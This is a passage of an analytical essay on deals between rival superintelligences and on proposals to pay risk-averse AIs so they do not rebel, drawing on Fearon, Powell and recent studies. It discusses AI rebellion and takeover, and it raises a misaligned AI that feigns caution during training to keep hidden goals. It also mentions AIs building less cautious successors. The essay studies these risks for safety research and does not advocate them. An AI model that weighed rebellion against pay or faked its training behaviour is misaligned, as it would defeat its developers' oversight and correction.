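A front-runner could offer its rival better terms for accepting defeat, as well as threatening it or blocking its attacks. The trailing agent would then have something to lose by taking a desperate risk, like bank owners with their own capital at stake or a dictator who has been offered safe exile. But the trailing agent would have to believe the offer, and it would have to decide shortly before the front-runner became strong enough to break its promise.

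### Paying an AI not to rebel

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose paying AI systems to cooperate with people. They worry that an AI might end up with a goal its developers never intended, such as making paperclips. If it pursued that goal openly, the developers would modify it or shut it down, so it would have little to lose by rebelling, even if the rebellion might fail. If the company paid it a wage and let it spend the money on paperclips, subject to some checks, it would lose the wage if it rebelled and failed.

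An AI that was indifferent to risk could be impossibly expensive. If it had an even chance of taking over the universe, it would want more than half the universe in return for holding back. The proposal is therefore to train AIs to be risk-averse about resources, with this utility function as an example:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future wages. The first $100 gives the AI a utility of 0.63, and the second adds only 0.23. However rich the AI gets, its utility never exceeds 1.

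Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. The AI also doubts people's honesty and thinks they are only 51% likely to pay. It prefers to cooperate if the payment, x, satisfies

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50

This takes about $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, that is a wage of about ten cents a day.

The deal works only if the AI thinks payment is likelier than a successful rebellion, and here the chances are 51% and 50%. No payment can be worth more than 1 to the AI, so the offer can never be worth more than 0.51. If the AI thought people were only 49% likely to pay, even an offer of the entire universe would not be enough. Forethought acknowledges that an AI powerful enough to be almost sure of winning would therefore rebel anyway.

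Developers would have a lot of room for error in how risk-averse they made the AI. One that was 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about $3.94 million in the same situation, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be cheap for a superintelligence's work. Extreme risk aversion would cause a different problem, because the AI might give up a 51% chance of $394 for a 99% chance of stealing $10 and getting away with it.

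### Outbidding a long shot

The proposal concerns people and the AIs they have trained. Extending it to rival superintelligences is an inference, and the front-runner would be in a weaker position than a developer because it could not train its rival to be cautious and might not know how cautious the rival already was. But a trailing agent should be easier to make a deal with in one respect, because its gamble will probably fail and even a fairly doubtful promise may look better.

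Suppose the gamble has a 1% chance of winning everything, and the trailing agent thinks the front-runner is 5% likely to keep its promise. A failed gamble and a broken promise both leave the agent with nothing. If nothing is worth 0 and everything is worth 1, the agent settles when

0.05 × u(offer) > 0.01

The offer therefore has to give the agent a utility of more than 0.2. An agent with linear utility needs over 20% of everything, while one with square-root utility needs over 4%, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. The AI in Forethought's example needs about $22.

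| Chance that the front-runner keeps its promise | Offer needed, linear utility | Offer needed, square-root utility | Offer needed, Forethought's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% | $2 |
| 5% | 20% | 4% | $22 |
| 2% | 50% | 25% | $69 |
| 1% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

A cautious enough agent will give up a gamble that is unlikely to succeed, even for a promise that it expects the front-runner to break. But if it thinks the promise is no more likely to be kept than the gamble is to succeed, it will gamble however cautious it is.

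The front-runner must also be willing to give up enough of the prize. If it has linear utility, a gamble with a 1% chance of success lowers its expected winnings by only 1%, so it would not give up 4% or 20% to prevent it. It would give up more if a failed gamble would do a lot of damage. If failure would destroy a tenth of the prize, for example, the front-runner expects 99% of 90%, or about 89%, without a deal. It would then give up as much as 11% to prevent the gamble, which is enough for the square-root agent but not for the linear one.

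A front-runner that planned to cheat could offer any amount, so a very generous offer might make the trailing agent suspicious. But keeping a $22 promise costs a superintelligence practically nothing. Cautious agents are therefore easier to pay off, both because they want less and because they have more reason to believe they will get it.

### Why the winner might break its promise

Fighting usually destroys something, so two rivals who foresee how a fight would go should be able to find a division that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes fail to agree on one. One answer is that each side hides its strength or its willingness to fight to get better terms. Another is the *commitment problem*, in which the rivals can find a good deal but at least one will have a reason to break it later.

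Suppose the trailing agent has a 20% chance of winning a fight this year and no chance from next year onwards. Each side would lose the equivalent of 5% of the prize by fighting, whoever wins, and both sides have linear utility. The trailing agent expects 15% of the prize from fighting and the front-runner expects 75%, so both would prefer a 20–80 split to a fight.

But by next year the trailing agent will be too weak to stop the front-runner from taking everything, so it can count only on what it receives this year. If a year's use of the prize is worth a tenth of the total, the front-runner can give it at most 10% this year. The trailing agent expects 15% from fighting, so it fights, even though both sides agree about the odds and know that a better deal exists.

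This is Fearon's explanation of *preventive war*, in which a declining state attacks while it still can. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an attack. His example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders were alarmed by the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, where its interests conflicted with those of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia would have had good reason to push for more, so Germany couldn't have trusted the promise. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War on its own.

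The speed of the change matters a great deal, because an agent that would gamble in a fast race could accept a settlement in a slow one. Powell shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war that political scientists had treated separately. In the example, suppose the trailing agent's chance of winning a fight fell from 20% to 15% and then stayed there. From next year, the front-runner would still have to leave the agent 10% to prevent a fight. If the front-runner also gave it everything this year, the agent would get 19% in total, which is better than fighting.

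Powell also shows that a deal that is better for both rivals exists even if they enjoy risk or are competing for something they can't divide. This matters for an agent that cares only about outright victory and would not value a 20% share. Fearon suggests that states could in principle draw lots for a prize they can't split. If the trailing agent trusted the front-runner as little as before, it would want more than a 20% chance of winning the draw to give up a gamble with a 1% chance of success. But the front-runner would have to promise to hand over everything if it lost the draw, and that promise is even harder to believe.

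People often keep promises because they expect to deal with each other again, but this may not give the front-runner a reason to keep its promises to the loser. Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. A gunslinger who is shot can't punish the betrayal, so the prospect of future dealings doesn't protect either of them. Similarly, a superintelligence that had permanently defeated its only rival would have no other rival whose trust it needed.

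The front-runner might also find it expensive to guard against a rival that it lets survive. According to Powell, a state may choose war because guarding against an enemy indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. A front-runner could avoid most of that cost by insisting that its rival disarm, but the rival would then be protected only by the front-runner's promise not to destroy it.

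The 5% figure for trust could therefore be too high, but it could also be too low, because the front-runner might value honesty for its own sake, or its developers might have trained it to keep its word. The trailing agent would need evidence of this from before the race was decided.

### Making the promise believable

The simplest remedy is for the front-runner to give the trailing agent some of what it wants early. If the trailing agent wants to protect forests, the front-runner could start protecting them now, and the years of protection would be worth something even if the front-runner later stopped. In the example with the sudden loss of power, the front-runner could hand over only 10% of the prize in time, while fighting offers a 20% chance of winning all of it. A linear agent would still fight, but a square-root agent would accept, because a certain 10% is worth 32% as much to it as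 the whole prize.

However, like an offer of exile, a payment gives the trailing agent no reason to hold back if it would keep the money after a failed gamble. The front-runner would do better to pay in instalments and stop if it discovered preparations for an attack. This would work only if the front-runner could detect those preparations and enough of the payments arrived while the trailing agent could still fight.

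The front-runner could also hand over some of the sources of its power. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by limiting its own new strength, because it can then avoid an attack. European states sometimes did something similar, called "compensation", by letting their rivals make gains to match their own. A front-runner could share chips or research to stop the gap between it and its rival from growing. It would have to prefer a smaller lead to the risk of a desperate attack, and be confident that the transfer wouldn't put its rival ahead.

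Verification would help with some promises more than others. The front-runner would want to know that its rival had no hidden copies or sabotage plans, and the rival would want to know that the front-runner was keeping to the terms. But detecting a broken promise is little use to an agent too weak to respond. In Fearon's model of preventive war, the two sides fight even though neither has any secrets. Inspection is more useful if it confirms something the front-runner can't easily reverse, such as the dismantling of a chip factory.

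A third party could punish whichever side broke the deal, as courts do with ordinary contracts. Forethought suggests that companies could set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests, or that governments could let AIs own property and make contracts. Such arrangements could work while people can still enforce the law against the company. To guarantee a settlement between superintelligences, the third party would have to remain strong enough to punish the winner and be willing to do so. No one could play this role against a front-runner that can defeat everyone, unless it still depended on others. Governments that controlled its electricity or chip supply, for example, might be able to punish it until it no longer needed them.

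Shared control would stop power from shifting, so the losing side wouldn't have to rely on the front-runner to keep a promise afterwards. For example, both sides might have to approve the training of any stronger system, and the most powerful data centres might run only if both supplied a key. This would need very good verification, because either side could evade the controls by secretly building a data centre elsewhere. The front-runner would also have to give up its chance of complete victory, which it might do only if it greatly feared the damage from a desperate gamble.

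The most ambitious remedy is to build some of the trailing agent's goals into the winner. A winner that wanted to protect forests, for example, would have no reason to break a promise to protect them. The rivals might jointly design a successor with both sets of goals and then hand control to it. They would need a reliable way to give an AI particular goals, a way for each to check the result, and some assurance that the successor wouldn't later change itself. Forethought calls current methods of shaping AIs' goals "blunt instruments", though superintelligences might have better ones.

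The rivals would also have to combine their goals carefully. Suppose the successor maximized a weighted sum of the two, with 80% of the weight on the front-runner's goal and 20% on the trailing agent's. If each unit of resources were equally useful for either goal, the successor would spend everything on the front-runner's. To give the trailing agent's goal a fifth of the resources, the rivals would have to make the successor care about the division itself, or make it value each extra unit less as a goal received more.

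### Restraint between states

If the United States and China promised not to attack each other's AI projects, as Mazarr recommends, they would need to make those promises believable. The United States could adopt its promise as official doctrine and be open about its military posture. The two countries could work together against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to create biological weapons. The United States could also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it intended to subjugate others.

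A country that has watched the front-runner use each new advantage sparingly has less reason to expect total defeat, and so less reason to take desperate risks. But a front-runner that planned to dominate later could also show restraint until it was ready. Restraint is better evidence of its intentions if the front-runner gives up something valuable, or if it could already have taken advantage of its rival and didn't.

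Mazarr accepts that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. The plan also includes better intelligence about rivals' progress and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. He argues that keeping up would help the United States avoid the kind of fear that leads to desperate acts. The same is presumably true of China, so if either country wants a calm rival, it might have to let that rival keep up too.

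Mazarr's plan is best suited to the commitment problem if he is right that superintelligence will arrive gradually. Each side would then remain able to retaliate for years if the other broke its word, and each could test the other's promises on small matters first. If one side might become unbeatable within months, its rival could infer much less from its earlier restraint about how it would behave afterward.

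### Objections to paying

If the front-runner compensates dangerous rivals for accepting defeat, they have a reason to become more dangerous. Suppose the front-runner has a 5% chance of keeping its promise. Doubling the gamble's chance of success from 1% to 2% then raises the smallest offer the linear agent would accept from 20% to 40% of everything. The minimum rises from 4% to 16% for the square-root agent, and from $22 to $51 for Forethought's example AI. A trailing agent might invest in sabotage just to get a better offer.

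The front-runner could reduce this incentive by announcing in advance what it would give any rival that stayed peaceful, and refusing to raise the offer in response to threats. The offer would have to be high enough to satisfy the rivals it most feared, so the others would get more than they needed to stay peaceful. If the offer was too low, the front-runner would have to either let a rival gamble or break its policy and offer more.

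Some agents will want things that nobody should give them. An AI that likes paperclips could have a warehouse of them without hurting anyone, but an AI that wants people to suffer could do terrible harm with 4% of the world's resources. Forethought proposes that people vet how AIs spend their wages, which is easier when the wages are small. Two superintelligences might also avoid a fight by dividing up everything that people own, which would prevent a desperate gamble but leave people with nothing.

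What the front-runner gives the trailing agent to accept defeat may also strengthen it enough to improve its next gamble. In 1939, the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. This led to a damaging war that Fearon thinks both countries wanted to avoid.

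Forethought replies that small payments add little to the power that AIs will have anyway. It compares the policy to a dictator giving generals expensive wine. The generals already command troops, so the wine hardly helps them stage a coup, but it may make them less inclined to try. This argument is convincing for payments of ten cents a day, but much less so for a rival that wants a fifth of the world's computing power.

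The front-runner could offer concessions that don't make its rival more powerful. For example, it could protect forests for a rival that cared about them, without giving it any computers. If it had to transfer computing power, it could transfer a little at a time and watch how the rival used it. Fearon notes that concessions of this kind lead to war only when even the smallest possible transfer would sharply change the odds. Computing power is easy to divide, but a single research breakthrough might not be.

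### Would trained caution last?

The deals that require the front-runner to give up the least depend on the trailing agent being very cautious, and its developers would have to have made it cautious before the race reached a crisis. They can safely train it only on small gambles, and then hope that it would be as cautious about a gamble on taking over the world.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested a milder version of this jump in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then gave it choices with far higher stakes. Forethought describes the results as substantial but imperfect.

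Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make caution part of a model's personality. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four models to behave as if they were always following these descriptions. They then compared these models with others trained on sample answers to questions about gambles.

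The results varied a lot between models. When the researchers changed the question format, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on sample answers. For two Gemma models, training on sample answers worked at least as well as character training. One character-trained Gemma model became too cautious and refused good gambles on every question designed to test exactly how cautious it was.

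The failures of the models trained on sample answers are more worrying for a race. When Dhoot and colleagues removed the list of options and let the models divide a budget freely, these models often put all of it into the gamble. An AI in a real race would also have to come up with its own options. As in the simulated races and crises, the models had nothing of their own at stake.

A misaligned AI might also pretend to be cautious during training to keep its real goals. Forethought hopes that developers can instil caution before an AI understands its situation well enough to pretend, and cites an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously. But a trait that developers can instil with so few examples might also be easy to remove. A company losing a race could retrain its AI to take more risks, or the AI could build a less cautious successor.

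Forethought's example AI would also be unusually easy to threaten. If it considered some outcome as bad as a $500 debt, it would refuse any gamble that risked that outcome unless the chance of success was above 99.3%. That would make the AI easy to deter, but it could also let an extortionist control it. Forethought argues that AIs would usually trust their own developers' offers more than an outsider's. If so, outsiders might find such an AI harder to steer, but that would include a front-runner offering it something in exchange for peace.

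Even if an AI stayed cautious, its caution would restrain only the gambles it took for itself. Forethought points out that investment funds pay cautious traders in ways that encourage them to take risks with the fund's money, and that people could do the same with cautious AIs. A government that expected to lose the race could pay its risk-averse AI a guaranteed wage to carry out a desperate attack. The front-runner would then have to offer both the government and its AI a settlement worth keeping.
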